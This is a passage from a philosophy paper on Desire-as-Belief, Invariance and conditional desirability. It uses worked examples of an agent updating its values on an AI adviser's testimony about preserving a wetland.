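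Hájek and Pettit come close to accepting this. They suggest that their way of avoiding Lewis's results may not violate the spirit of Hume's view, since he surely meant to separate desires from beliefs about a world independent of desire, not from beliefs about how one's own desires were formed. They seem right about Hume, but an agent that defers about value needs its desires to respond to something other than those desires.

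### The Rembrandt case

People do not always know what they want, so they can learn from a report about their own values. An AI that has read years of someone's messages might estimate that person's values better than he or she can. Russell and Hawthorne, whose theorems concern related principles about value, consider the principle that if you learn that you value A at 10, you should then value A at 10. They discuss it as a possible way of making those related principles indexical, and give a counterexample to it.

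You are looking at a painting that is either a real Rembrandt or an excellent forgery. If it is real, you can rule out that it is a forgery, but if it is a forgery, you can't rule out either possibility and consider them equally likely. The world where it is real is worth 15 and the world where it is a forgery is worth 5. Let A be a proposition that is true either way, such as that you own the painting.

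| Actual world | Worlds you cannot rule out | Your value for A |
|---|---|---|
| Real Rembrandt | Real | 15 |
| Forgery | Real, forgery | (15 + 5) / 2 = 10 |

The painting is a forgery, so you value A at 10. You do not know that this is your value because, for all you know, the painting is real, in which case your value would be 15. Someone now tells you, correctly, that you value A at 10. You can infer that the painting is a forgery, since otherwise your value would have been 15, and this lowers your value for A from 10 to 5.

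You can recognise a real Rembrandt but, when shown a forgery, cannot tell that you have failed to recognise one. This may seem strange, but Russell and Hawthorne point out that philosophers often describe other situations in this way. For example, a person with a body may be able to rule out being a brain in a vat, even though a deceived brain in a vat cannot rule out having a body. Some philosophers would deny that such cases are possible, because they think anyone who knows something can also know that they know it.

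That denial would protect the principle but make it useless for testimony, because an AI could tell agents nothing about their own values that they didn't already know. If agents can be ignorant of their values, a report can inform them, but they cannot safely adopt the number in it. In the Rembrandt case, your value of 10 was an average that reflected your ignorance, which the report removed. Russell and Hawthorne also mention a simpler doubt, raised by two referees, about why learning your old value should commit you to having the same value in your new state.

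Conditioning correctly takes you from 10 to 5, the value of a world with a forgery. It can do this because the two worlds were worth 15 and 5 all along, and the report about your attitudes only helped you work out which one you were in.

### Like minds and ideal standards

Hájek and Pettit's assumption that minds are alike might give the AI's approval more authority. If the AI's mind works as the agent's does, T is evidence about the attitude the agent would form with the right inputs and reasoning. Let D be the proposition that attitudes formed this way would favour preservation. Suppose the agent cares about D, so that preserving the wetland is worth 10 if D is true and −4 if it is not. If T raises the agent's credence in D from 0.5 to 0.8, V(A) rises from 3 to 7.2, as it did when T was evidence for a fixed Å.

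The agent can defer to the AI again, but D is a fixed proposition, which is the same for both of them and does not change as either learns. Lewis's proof therefore works again with D in place of Å, because learning "A or D" raises C(D) and leaves V(A) where it was. So the agent's desire has to depend on D in the way Price or Broome proposed. Both can still use "good" to report their own attitudes, but the agent is deferring to the AI about D.

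The result is the same for an idealised standard, on which "good" means what the agent would want if it knew all the facts. With full information, the agent would know which world is actual, but in Jeffrey's theory it would value that world exactly as it does now. So what it would want with full information depends on the facts and on values it already has, and does not shift as its credences change. The standard can still differ between agents, as Campbell proposed, as long as each agent keeps its own standard.

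How likely the AI is to share the agent's way of judging is itself uncertain, and disagreement is evidence about it. The following calculation is not from the literature. Suppose the agent doubts that D is true, with C(D) = 0.1, and is 70% confident that the AI's mind is like its own. If so, the AI praises preservation with probability 0.8 when D is true and 0.2 when it is not, which gives the agent an overall probability of praise of

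0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.26.

If their minds are not alike, the AI's verdict is equally likely to go either way, whether or not D is true. When the AI does praise preservation, the agent's credence that their minds are alike falls to

(0.7 × 0.26) / (0.7 × 0.26 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.182 / 0.332, or about 0.55.

The agent's credence in D rises only to about 0.21, and V(A) rises from −2.6 to about −1.0. If the agent had been certain that its mind and the AI's were alike, V(A) would have reached 0.3. Hájek and Pettit imagine speakers who assume their minds are alike and conclude from any disagreement that someone has made a mistake. An agent that is unsure of this can also explain a disagreement by a difference between the minds, and it should give that explanation more weight when the AI's verdict is more surprising.

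### What is right for an agent to do

The word "right" suits the loophole better than "good" does, because what is right can depend on an agent's credences while goodness stays fixed. Consequentialists hold that the right option is the one that best promotes the good. Hájek and Pettit describe two ways of making this relative to an agent. Rightness could depend on what the agent takes to be good, or on how likely the agent thinks each option is to lead to good outcomes. They concede that the first may be implausible by itself, since most people think an agent can be mistaken about what is good. Frank Jackson has defended a version of the second, and Peter Menzies and Graham Oddie have argued against it.

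Suppose that preserving the wetland is in fact good, and so worth 10, while losing it is worth 5. A perfectly informed agent would preserve it. But before the agent in the example hears from the AI, it has credence 0.5 that preservation is good. Preservation would be worth −4 if it were not good, so the agent expects it to be worth only 3. If rightness depends on the agent's own credences, the right option for this agent is not to preserve the wetland.

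Now the AI says that preservation is good, in a sense of "good" that does not depend on anybody's attitudes. The agent's credence that it is good rises to 0.8, the expected goodness of preservation rises to 7.2, and preserving the wetland becomes the right option. The content of "preserving it is right for me" has changed, because it now concerns the agent's new credences. This change is harmless, because the agent can calculate what is right from its credences about goodness, which the AI's statement has altered in the ordinary way. Hájek and Pettit compare "right" with "rational" in decision theory, where an option is rational for an agent if it maximises that agent's expected utility. Nobody finds it odd that new information can change which option is rational.

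Even so, the strength of the agent's desire comes from expected goodness, not from its credence that preserving the wetland is right. An agent that can do the arithmetic will be certain that it is right whether it expects preservation to be worth 7.2 or 5.1.

The AI might skip goodness and say only that preserving the wetland is right. If this means right by the agent's present credences, the agent can check the calculation and see that the AI is wrong. But the AI may mean that preservation would be right by its own credences, if it were in the agent's position. The agent can then infer that the AI expects preservation to be worth more than 5. By the earlier result about Total Trust, an agent that totally trusts the AI's estimates of goodness must now assign preservation a desirability of at least 5, and so should no longer prefer to lose the wetland. Hájek and Pettit make a similar point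 informally. If two people value the same things but disagree about what is right, one may have information the other lacks, so they can learn from each other.

Non-consequentialists think that a right act must itself display some of the qualities that make things good, even if another act would promote those qualities more effectively. They might reject a violent act, such as a war expected to end all wars, even if it would prevent greater violence. Hájek and Pettit argue that credences matter on this view too. Someone who resolves never to harm others may still be unsure whether a particular act will harm anyone, and someone who resolves to keep promises has to rely on memory to know what they promised.

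Here an adviser also has to consider who would be acting. Suppose the agent promised a neighbour that it would preserve the wetland, and the AI made no such promise. What would be right for the AI to do with the land is then a poor guide to what is right for the agent. The AI can still remind the agent of the promise, or point out that draining one corner would break it. Both statements would be true regardless of what the agent or the AI approved of, and an agent that cares about keeping its word can condition on them like any other facts.

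## Keeping facts and values in separate propositions

Lewis broke Independence by having the agent learn propositions such as "A or Å", which mix fact with value. Bradley and List consider an agent that learns only facts. In their model, Å keeps the same content and the agent conditions in the usual way, yet Desire-as-Belief, Invariance and Independence all hold whatever facts the agent learns.

### Worlds as pairs

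Each possible world in the model is a pair (f, e). The factual state f covers everything except value, including whether the wetland is preserved and what anyone has said about it. The evaluative state e is roughly a complete theory of value, and it settles which factual states are good. A proposition is purely factual if f alone determines whether it is true, and purely evaluative if e alone does.

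Any factual state f can be combined with any evaluative state e. Many philosophers would object that what is good depends on the other facts, so two worlds with the same factual state could not differ in value. Bradley and List reply that an agent who doesn't know the correct theory of value must leave several evaluative states open for the same factual state. They think a theory of rational belief should work with the possibilities the agent cannot rule out.

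They then make an assumption about credences, which we can call the product rule:

C(f, e) = C_F(f) × C_E(e),

where C_F is the agent's credence function for factual states and C_E is its credence function for evaluative states.

Suppose A is purely factual and Å is purely evaluative. To find C(A ∧ Å), we add up the credences of all the pairs in which f makes A true and e makes Å true. Because each credence is a product, the sum factorises:

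C(A ∧ Å) = (sum of C_F(f) over the states where A is true) × (sum of C_E(e) over the states where Å is true) = C(A) × C(Å).

Dividing by C(A) gives Independence, C(Å given A) = C(Å).

Bradley and List obtain Desire-as-Belief by definition, setting V(A) equal to C(Å) for purely factual propositions. In the simple version of the wetland example, Jeffrey's averages give the same result. Worlds where the wetland is preserved are worth 1 or 0, so V(A) = C(Å given A), which is Price's equation, and Independence turns this into C(Å). Invariance follows too, since after the agent learns A,

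V_new(A) = C(Å given A) = C(Å) = V(A).

Now let the agent learn any purely factual proposition E. It discards the pairs whose factual state conflicts with E and divides the credence of each remaining pair by C(E):

C_new(f, e) = [C_F(f) / C(E)] × C_E(e).

The part in brackets is the agent's new credence in f, and C_E has not changed, so the new credences also obey the product rule. The same proof applies after any number of factual discoveries.

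### Advice about birds

The proof needs Å to be purely evaluative, and this is a severe restriction. Suppose the agent is 90% confident that preserving a wetland with a rare bird is good, 30% confident that preserving one without the bird is good, and undecided about whether the bird is there. If the bird's presence has no bearing on whether the wetland is preserved, then

V(A) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6.

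Finding the bird raises V(A) to 0.9. Under the product rule, no factual discovery can change the agent's credence in a purely evaluative proposition. The truth of "preserving this wetland is good" depends partly on the bird, so that proposition is not purely evaluative. Bradley and List therefore think the least objectionable version of Desire-as-Belief covers only complete factual descriptions. For less specific propositions, V(A) and C(Å) may differ.

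Factual advice can still change what the agent wants without changing any of the agent's views about value. If an AI analyses recordings from the wetland and its report makes the agent 80% confident that the bird is there, V(A) rises to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78. To isolate advice about value, suppose from now on that the agent already knows every fact that matters to whether preservation is good, so its remaining uncertainty about Å is purely evaluative.

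### Three claims that cannot all be true

Bradley and List use their model to argue that Lewis's proof forces a choice among three claims:

1. An agent's desire for A always equals its credence that A is good.
2. Learning that A is true never changes the agent's desire for A.
3. The truth of A is sometimes evidence about whether A is good, either at the outset or after the agent has learned something else.

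A Humean gives up Desire-as-Belief, the claim that desire equals belief about the good. A defender of Desire-as-Belief who accepts the product rule keeps Invariance and denies that A is ever evidence about Å. Another defender might admit that A can be such evidence and give up Invariance. Bradley and List think nobody would plausibly hold both Desire-as-Belief and Invariance while admitting that A can be evidence about Å. In their view, Lewis's proof is valid only if A and Å can become correlated, and if they can, we should expect learning A to change how much the agent wants it.

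Lewis defended Invariance by arguing that a world includes a hypothesis about what is good, so changes of opinion cannot alter its value. Bradley and List reply with the example of the decathlon, a contest of ten events. The factual state is how an athlete performs in each event, and the evaluative state is the standard by which those performances determine how good the athlete is. If you are a poor sprinter and a good high-jumper, you will prefer worlds where the standard favours high-jumpers. If you then learn that you will sprint well, you might instead prefer worlds where it favours sprinters. Bradley and List infer that the value of a world can change with your beliefs about your likely achievements.

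The example does not quite establish this. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that you will do well in just one of the two events, and that a result is worth 9 to you if the standard favours that event and 4 if it favours the other.

| | Standard favours jumping | Standard favours sprinting |
|---|---|---|
| You jump well and sprint badly | 9 | 4 |
| You sprint well and jump badly | 4 | 9 |
| Average if you are 80% confident of jumping well | 8 | 5 |
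| Average if you are 80% confident of sprinting well | 5 | 8 |

Your preference between the standards reverses, but none of the four combinations of result and standard changes in value. Lewis could accept this as ordinary averaging, and there are better arguments against Invariance.

### Why the product rule rules out deference

That an AI said that preserving the wetland is good is a fact about the AI. Someone with no views about wetlands could confirm it from a transcript. T is therefore purely factual, and the product rule gives

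C(Å given T) = C(Å) = 0.5.

By the same rule, C(T given Å) and C(T given ¬Å) both equal C(T), so the likelihood ratio of T is 1. An agent that obeys the rule must treat every adviser on pure value like the complete flatterer, whose praise was no evidence. V(A) stays at 0.5 in the simple version of the example and at 3 in the version with degrees of value. Bradley and List do not discuss testimony, but the assumption that lets Desire-as-Belief hold in their model also makes value deference impossible.

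The product rule stops much more than AI advice from affecting the agent's credence in Å. It also excludes the fact that a hundred thoughtful people agree that preservation is good, and the fact that the agent felt horrified when it pictured the bulldozers. People can distrust moral testimony without going this far. McGrath, in *Skepticism about pure moral deference*, defends the view that someone who simply defers on a moral question cannot do the right thing for the reasons that make it right. That may be true even if the adviser's word is excellent evidence about what is right.

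The product rule does not follow from separating "is" from "ought". *Against inferential moral knowledge* defends Hume's Law, the principle that we cannot infer moral conclusions from wholly non-moral premises. An agent can learn from the AI without violating that principle, because it starts with the view that the AI is four times as likely to praise preservation if preservation is good, and this view is partly about what is good.

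Inferences in the other direction, from values to facts, can look even worse. In *Ought to Is*, Basl and Coons (2017) imagine a student who is convinced that it is never wrong to maximise utility and always wrong to kill an innocent child. The student concludes that killing an innocent child never maximises utility. The conclusion follows from the premises, but this seems an absurd way to learn about the world. The product rule would explain why, since it prevents evaluative discoveries from changing factual beliefs.

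A complete ban on such inferences would be too strong, however. If one proposition is evidence for another, the second is also evidence for the first. In the wetland example, T raises the agent's credence in Å from 0.5 to 0.8, so learning Å would raise its credence in T from 0.5 to 0.8. Someone who is sure that preservation is good and trusts the AI should expect the AI to say so, which is a legitimate inference from a value to a fact.

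### Lewis's conflict returns

The pairs themselves do not require the product rule, because an agent can leave every combination of facts and values open and still think some more likely than others. The table compares credences that obey the rule with those of the agent in the wetland example, who trusts the AI.

| Factual state | Å, product rule | ¬Å, product rule | Å, trusted AI | ¬Å, trusted AI |
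|---|---|---|---|---|
| A ∧ T | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| A ∧ ¬T | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| ¬A ∧ T | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| ¬A ∧ ¬T | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

Each figure for the trusted AI is a product of three numbers. For example, the first is C(A) × C(Å) × C(T given Å) = 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.20. Both agents start with C(Å) = C(Å given A) = 0.5, so Independence holds for both.

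The next result is derived here and does not come from Bradley and List. Suppose the local paper runs the headline "Boost for wetland" if the council has decided to preserve the wetland or if the AI has said that preserving it is good, but not otherwise. The agent knows this and sees only the headline, so it learns "A or T". This proposition is purely factual, unlike Lewis's "A or Å". For the agent that trusts the AI, it eliminates the bottom row of the table, leaving a total credence of

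C(A or T) = 1 − (0.05 + 0.20) = 0.75.

The remaining worlds where Å is true have a credence of 0.20 + 0.05 + 0.20 = 0.45, so

C(Å given "A or T") = 0.45 / 0.75 = 0.6.

The headline has eliminated no world where the wetland is preserved. Among those worlds, the ones where Å is true have a credence of 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25 out of 0.5. Therefore

C_new(Å given A) = 0.25 / 0.5 = 0.5.

Independence now fails, even though the agent has learned only a fact. Desire-as-Belief fails too, because Jeffrey's rule leaves V(A) at 0.5 while C(Å) is now 0.6. In the version with degrees of value, V(A) stays at 3, but the unconditional expectation is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−4) = 4.4.

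The agent's beliefs are reasonable. If the council has decided to preserve the wetland, that decision is enough to explain the headline, so the headline gives no reason to think that the AI said anything. A has therefore become evidence against Å.

The conflict grows as the adviser improves. Let s be the probability that the AI judges correctly, whether or not preservation is good. The same calculation gives

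C(Å given "A or T") = (0.25 + 0.25s) / 0.75 = (1 + s)/3.

If s is 0.5, the AI is useless and the credence stays at 0.5. If s is 1, the AI praises preservation exactly when it is good, and the credence rises to 2/3, as it did when the agent learned "A or Å". A trusted adviser's statement can therefore play the role of Å in Lewis's proof, even though it is an ordinary fact.

The failure does not depend on these numbers. Russell and Hawthorne prove that Desire-as-Belief requires Å to be independent of "A or B" for every proposition B. Substituting T for B leads to a general result, also derived here. Suppose the agent thinks that T could be true whether or not A is. Suppose also that Independence holds now and would still hold after the agent learned either "A or T" or T alone.

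1. Learning "A or T" does not change C(Å given A). If Independence holds both before and after, C(Å) cannot change either, so C(Å given "A or T") = C(Å).

2. "A or T" covers two cases, A and ¬A ∧ T, so C(Å given "A or T") is an average of C(Å given A) and C(Å given ¬A ∧ T). The average and C(Å given A) both equal C(Å). Therefore C(Å given ¬A ∧ T) = C(Å).

3. If Independence holds after the agent learns T, then C(Å given A ∧ T) = C(Å given T). But C(Å given T) is an average of C(Å given A ∧ T) and C(Å given ¬A ∧ T), so all three must be equal. By step 2, C(Å given T) = C(Å).

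So T is no evidence about Å. Independence can still hold after the agent learns new facts only if the AI's word is no evidence on questions of pure value, whether or not the agent's other credences obey the product rule.

### Taking the AI's word without treating it as evidence

A defender of the product rule might let the AI change the agent's evaluative beliefs directly. On hearing T, the agent would set C_E(Å) to 0.8 by Jeffrey's generalised rule and update its credences in factual states on T. The new credences would still be products, so all three conditions would hold, and V(A) would be 0.8.

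But the product rule gives the agent no reason to choose 0.8. That number came from the AI's likelihood ratio of 4, and under the rule the ratio is 1. The change would also fail the test of durability. If the agent later learned that the AI praises every wetland, the discovery would be purely factual, so conditioning on it would leave C(Å) at 0.8. The agent would have to adjust C(Å) directly a second time, again without guidance from its credences.

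Therefore, as long as Å keeps its content and the agent learns by conditioning, an agent that treats testimony as evidence about value must give up either Invariance or the equation of desire with unconditional belief. If it gives up the equation, it can follow Price and keep V(A) at 0.5 after seeing the headline, because its credence in Å given A is still 0.5. If it keeps the equation and gives up Invariance, V(A) must rise to 0.6 after the headline, then fall back to 0.5 when the agent learns that the wetland will be preserved.

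## Conditional desirability and the rejection of Invariance

It is not so strange for a desire to fade once the agent knows it will be satisfied. In Plato's *Symposium*, Socrates claims that people desire only what they do not already have. Jeffrey's theory has a similar consequence if the desirability of the tautology, V(⊤), stays at zero whatever the agent learns, as Jeffrey first assumed. *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* concludes that Lewis's own decision theory contradicts Invariance, which would make his proof unsound. But Lewis had derived Invariance from that same theory by putting the zero of desirability in a different place, so the objection is only as strong as the reasons for preferring the paper's zero to his.

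### Measuring desire from a moving zero

V(⊤) measures how good the agent expects things to be overall. In the second version of the wetland example, V(A) is 3, V(¬A) is 5 and the agent thinks the two outcomes equally likely, so V(⊤) starts at 4. To put the tautology at zero, we subtract 4 from every value. Preserving the wetland then has a desirability of −1 and losing it has +1, so preservation would be slightly bad news.

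Learning something changes what the agent expects overall, so the amount to subtract changes too. In 1999, Bradley proposed a formula that makes this adjustment. The conditional desirability of B given A is

V(B given A) = V(A ∧ B) − V(A).

Bradley (2022), in *Attitudes, deliberation and decisions*, explains the formula by analogy with conditional probability. The probability of getting wet given rain doesn't measure how likely rain is, because we have divided by the probability of rain. Likewise, the desirability of getting wet given rain doesn't measure how desirable rain is, because we have subtracted the desirability of rain, leaving the difference that getting wet makes when it rains. Because the formula is a subtraction, its result doesn't depend on where the original scale had its zero.

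Putting A in place of B gives

V(A given A) = V(A ∧ A) − V(A) = 0.

Once the agent has learned A, A is neutral. Before that, its desirability on the same measure was V(A) − V(⊤), so Invariance holds only for propositions that were already neutral.

Stefánsson argued in 2014 that this is the right result. As Schwarz summarises the argument, a proposition the agent already knows is no longer news, so it should have no news value. The value fades as the agent becomes more confident. Bradley and Stefánsson point out that if you are almost certain you will survive the day, you won't be excited to hear that you will, but you would be devastated to hear that you won't.

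They also appeal to economists' practice of measuring a desire by what someone would give up to satisfy it. You might pay a good deal to make A true while you are unsure about it, but nothing once you knew it was true. Bradley made this kind of argument in 1999. Suppose two independent goods are worth $5 each to you, so that having both is worth $10. If you already have one, you should be willing to pay $5 for the other. The formula gives 10 − 5 = 5, whereas Lewis's rule, on which the new desirability of B is V(A ∧ B), gives 10.

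Other tests favour Lewis's rule. Schwarz suggests asking how happy you would be with the state of affairs you had learned about. Supposing you have one good, learning that you have the other leaves you with both, which has desirability 10. He concludes that our ordinary notion of conditional desirability is too unclear to decide between the two measures, and that little depends on the choice. We can keep the values of worlds fixed as the agent learns or keep the tautology at zero, but not both. Schwarz compares arguing about which measure is correct to arguing about whether temperature is really in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Jeffrey made much the same point in 1977.

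In the wetland example, the AI's praise raises V(A) from 3 to 7.2 on the fixed scale. V(¬A) stays at 5, so V(⊤) rises to 0.5 × 7.2 + 0.5 × 5 = 6.1.

| | Before the AI speaks | After T | After T and A |
|---|---|---|---|
| V(A), fixed scale | 3 | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| V(¬A), fixed scale | 5 | 5 | – |
| V(⊤), fixed scale | 4 | 6.1 | 7.2 |
| A, measured from the tautology | −1 | 1.1 | 0 |
| ¬A, measured from the tautology | 1 | −1.1 | – |

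The dashes mark where the agent is certain of A and Jeffrey's formula no longer assigns ¬A a value. Until then, both scales give the same result for every comparison. Losing the wetland scores 2 higher than preserving it before the AI speaks, and preserving it scores 2.2 higher afterwards. Hearing T reverses the agent's preference whether or not Invariance holds.

### Worlds that evaluate themselves

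Lewis also defended Invariance by arguing that a fully specific world already includes a hypothesis about what is good, which he illustrated with a world of everlasting pain. *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* divides his argument into two claims, that such a world settles every question about goodness and that the answers settle how desirable a rational agent must find the world.

Bradley and Stefánsson grant the second claim for the sake of argument, as the principle that, on the supposition that A is good to degree i, the desirability of A is i. They reject the first claim. A world can settle whether pain is good without settling whether it would be good for that whole world to be actual. To settle both, it would have to include a proposition about its own goodness, such as "A is true, B is false, A would be good, and it would be good if all of this were so, including this clause". An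 anti-Humean doesn't need such propositions. Someone can believe that it would be good if it rained tomorrow without having a view on whether it would be good if that were good. In Bradley and List's model of fact–value pairs, purely factual propositions have halo propositions but the halo propositions have none of their own, and this is enough to state Desire-as-Belief.

This shows that the anti-Humean can avoid propositions that evaluate themselves, but Lewis can avoid them too. If a pair's factual state is everlasting pain and its evaluative state is a theory on which pain is the sole good, we can give the pair whatever value the theory assigns to everlasting pain. The theory then evaluates the pain and not itself, and the pair's value stays the same whatever the agent comes to believe. The values in the wetland example work this way. Bradley and Stefánsson could still insist on measuring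 the pair's value relative to the tautology, but then their case against Invariance depends on the choice of zero after all.

### Goodness levels that move

Broome's thesis implies Invariance if the levels of goodness stay fixed, so Bradley and Stefánsson let the levels depend on the agent's desirabilities. Let Gᵢ(V) be the set of worlds to which the agent currently assigns desirability gᵢ. Their revised thesis, Desire-as-Expectation*, is that

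V(A) = g₁ × C(G₁(V) given A) + g₂ × C(G₂(V) given A) + …

An agent that learns something now revises its credences, the desirabilities of the worlds, and the list of worlds at each level. The next table shows the last two revisions for the wetland agent, with the tautology's desirability always set to zero.

| Worlds | Level before the AI speaks | Level after T | Level after T and A |
|---|---|---|---|
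| Preserved, and preserving it is good | 6 | 3.9 | 2.8 |
| Preserved, and preserving it is not good | −8 | −10.1 | −11.2 |
| Not preserved | 1 | −1.1 | – |

After the agent learns T, its credence given A is 0.8 in the first row and 0.2 in the second, so the revised thesis gives V(A) = 0.8 × 3.9 + 0.2 × (−10.1) = 1.1. After it also learns A, the same weights give 0.8 × 2.8 + 0.2 × (−11.2) = 0. Both results match Bradley's formula.

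Every world's desirability drops by the same amount at each step, first by 2.1 and then by 1.1, so the order of the worlds and the distances between them never change. Bradley and Stefánsson use this to reassure objectivists, who might dislike the idea that how good something is depends on how likely it is. They argue that the facts about which worlds are better can be as objective as anyone wants, because only the numbers that represent those facts change. An objectivist who thinks the numbers are basic would have to explain where they come from and how anyone could measure them.

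Bradley and Stefánsson use an example from British politics to make the shifting levels seem natural. You think it would be very bad if the Liberal Democrats won the next general election. After hearing the party's leader set out its policies, you decide that the party isn't so bad. The proposition that they win still contains the same worlds, but it now sits higher among the levels of goodness, so Bradley and Stefánsson infer that the contents of the levels must have changed.

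The inference is unwarranted, because some of the worlds in which the Liberal Democrats win are better than others, so the proposition spans more than one level. As Bradley and Stefánsson themselves note, the speech makes the better worlds more likely and the worse ones less likely. This is enough to raise the average without any world changing its level, except to the extent that the zero has moved. The AI's praise of the wetland works in the same way.

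This makes their indexical goodness much less troublesome than Hájek and Pettit's, to which they compare it. On Hájek and Pettit's version, the halo proposition changes with the agent's attitudes, so the agent has to know its new desires before it can tell what the new proposition is. Here the agent can use its existing credences and values to calculate how much to subtract, so it can work out the new levels in advance, and value deference by conditioning is unaffected.

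Rejecting Invariance does less for Lewis's original target, the version of Desire-as-Belief on which V(A) is the expectation of how good A is, calculated with unconditional credences. Bradley and Stefánsson hope to rescue this version too, and argue that the proofs against it assume fixed contents. But the newspaper headline case shows that moving the zero is not enough to save it, though they do not discuss the case or make the following calculation. After the agent learns "A or T", its credence in A is 2/3, and on the fixed scale V(A) is still 3 and V(¬A) still 5. The value of the tautology is now (2/3) × 3 + (1/3) × 5, or about 3.67. Measured from there, preserving the wetland is at −0.67 and losing it is at 1.33, so losing it still leads by 2. The unconditional expectations are 4.4 and 5, a lead of only 0.6. Moving the zero subtracts the same number from both values, so it cannot reduce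 the lead from 2 to 0.6.

The gap would close only if the propositions about how good A is also changed in some way that the moving zero does not explain. The agent would then have to choose propositions to fit desires it already has, which was the difficulty with Hájek and Pettit's proposal.

The simple equation V(A) = C(Å) does even worse if Å keeps its content. Suppose the tautology's value stays at some constant t between 0 and 1. An agent that learns both A and Å is certain that A is good, so the equation requires V(A) to be 1. But the agent is now also certain of A, so V(A) equals the tautology's value, t. If the agent learns A and ¬Å instead, the equation requires V(A) to be 0, but V(A) is again t. Since t can't be both 1 and 0, the equation fails in at least one of these cases. Bradley and Stefánsson have given up the simple equation anyway, because of the case of Ann and Bob, but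 their way of rejecting Invariance could not have saved it.

### Birding, surfing and things already settled

The decision theorist James Joyce objects to treating every known or supposed event as neutral. As Bradley describes the dispute, Joyce wants an absolute measure of a proposition's desirability under a supposition, which is how good things are if both are true. Bradley's measure is relative and includes only what the proposition adds to the supposition.

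Joyce thinks we need the absolute measure in order to choose. In his example, someone must decide between birding and surfing without knowing whether a friend will bring binoculars or a wetsuit. Suppose, to add some numbers, that birding is worth 8 with binoculars and 2 without, that surfing is worth 9 with a wetsuit and 1 without, and that the friend has a 70% chance of bringing binoculars and otherwise brings a wetsuit. The situation as a whole is then worth 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 2 = 6.2 supposing the person goes birding, and 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 9 = 3.4 supposing they go surfing. But if we measure desirability from a new zero under each supposition, the situation as a whole is worth 0 in both cases, and we no longer have a reason to choose birding.

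Bradley replies that the calculation does not require comparing one situation from the standpoints of two different suppositions. It averages the present desirabilities of four combinations, such as birding with binoculars, so the person compares two outcomes from a single standpoint. Bradley accepts that both measures can be of interest, but finds it odd to combine an absolute measure of desirability with conditional probability, which is a relative measure of belief.

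The two sides therefore reach the same answer about choices. Their measures differ when an adviser comments on something already settled. Suppose the council has announced that it will preserve the wetland, and the agent is certain of this before the AI praises the decision. After the praise, V(A) rises from 3 to 7.2 on the absolute measure but stays at 0 on the relative measure, where value deference therefore seems to fail the transfer test.

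The improvement has not vanished, because the relative measure records it as the desirability of T:

V(T given A) = V(A ∧ T) − V(A) = 7.2 − 3 = 4.2.

The praise is excellent news for someone who feared that the council had made a mistake. But if asked only how much it wanted the wetland preserved, the agent would give the same answer before and after the praise, and that answer would not show what it had learned. Joyce's measure is better for recording an agent's view of what has already happened. If the council might still reverse its decision, the agent is no longer certain of A, and preservation regains some desirability on Bradley's measure too.

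### What an AI's number would mean

Suppose the AI does not merely call preservation good but reports a desirability of 0.22. If it measures from its own tautology, the number depends partly on how likely it thinks preservation is. The following calculations apply Bradley's formula to testimony, which the papers on Invariance do not do. Let p be the AI's credence in A, and let d be the lead, V(A) − V(¬A). The AI's neutral point is p × V(A) + (1 − p) × V(¬A), so

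V(A) − V(⊤) = (1 − p) × d.

Four AIs might agree that preservation is worth 7.2 and its loss 5, a lead of 2.2, and still report very different numbers.

| AI's credence that the wetland will be preserved | Reported desirability of preserving it | Reported desirability of losing it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.98 | −0.22 |
| 0.5 | 1.10 | −1.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.22 | −1.98 |
| 0.99 | 0.02 | −2.18 |

An agent with C(A) = 0.5 that simply adopted the third AI's 0.22 would undervalue preservation. Because it values the tautology at zero, it would have to value losing the wetland at −0.22, which puts preservation ahead by 0.44 instead of 2.2. It would then refuse to give up 1 unit of value to guarantee preservation, although the guarantee would be worth 1.1 to it. The agent can correct the report by dividing it by 1 − p, but only if the AI also states its credence, p. An AI certain of preservation would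 report 0 however good or bad it considered preservation.

Reporting the lead avoids this. An agent that hears "preserving the wetland is better than losing it by 2.2" can multiply 2.2 by its own 1 − C(A) to get 1.1, whatever the AI expects the council to do. The report also fits the earlier argument from Total Trust, which required goodness to have a fixed value in each world. A number measured from the AI's neutral point changes with the AI's credences, so it does not meet that requirement. But the agent and the AI agree that losing the wetland is worth 5 in every world. So if the AI reports that preservation leads by at least 2.2, the agent can infer that the AI's estimate of goodness given A is at least 7.2, and the argument applies as before.

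A difference can still mislead if it compares two states of information. Since the AI's first statement, preservation has become more desirable by 4.2 on the fixed scale but by 2.1 when measured from the tautology, because the tautology's desirability rose too. The change in preservation's lead is a safer measure because it is 4.2 on both scales, from −2 to 2.2.

Differences also depend on the unit, so the agent can't interpret a lead of 2.2 unless it knows how the AI's units compare with its own. The AI could avoid this problem by reporting the lead as a fraction of another difference. For example, a good preservation is worth 10 and losing the wetland is worth 5, so the lead is 0.44 of the 5-unit gap between them. This fraction stays the same under any change of zero or unit.

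### Wanting something if a moral theory is true

The same problem of scale arises for people who are unsure which moral theory is correct. One popular proposal is that they should maximise expected choiceworthiness, which is the sum of the values that the theories assign to an option, each weighted by the person's credence in that theory. Makins (2025), in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, illustrates this with a lottery winner who wants to give the money away. The winner has credence 0.4 in an impartial theory, which assigns 1,000 to a gift to the Malaria Consortium and 10 to a gift to the family. The winner has credence 0.6 in a theory that favours close relatives, which assigns 40 to the charity gift and 60 to the family gift. The expected choiceworthiness is therefore 424 for the charity gift and 40 for the family gift.

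But a theory that lets us compare differences in value does not usually fix the unit they are measured in. If we divide the impartial theory's numbers by 100, they still express the same view, but the expected values become 28 for the charity and about 36 for the family. Here too, adding a constant to one theory's numbers would not affect which option ranks higher, since it would change both expected values equally.

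Makins raises two further difficulties. Some moral views, such as the Ten Commandments, assign no numbers at all. And a theory that posits enormous differences can dominate the calculation even if the person is nearly sure that it is false. Makins traces all three problems to the same source, which is that the values come from the theories and not from the person who has to choose. The winner should instead ask how much he or she would desire each option, supposing that a given theory were true:

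ED(A) = d(A given M₁) × C(M₁) + d(A given M₂) × C(M₂) + …

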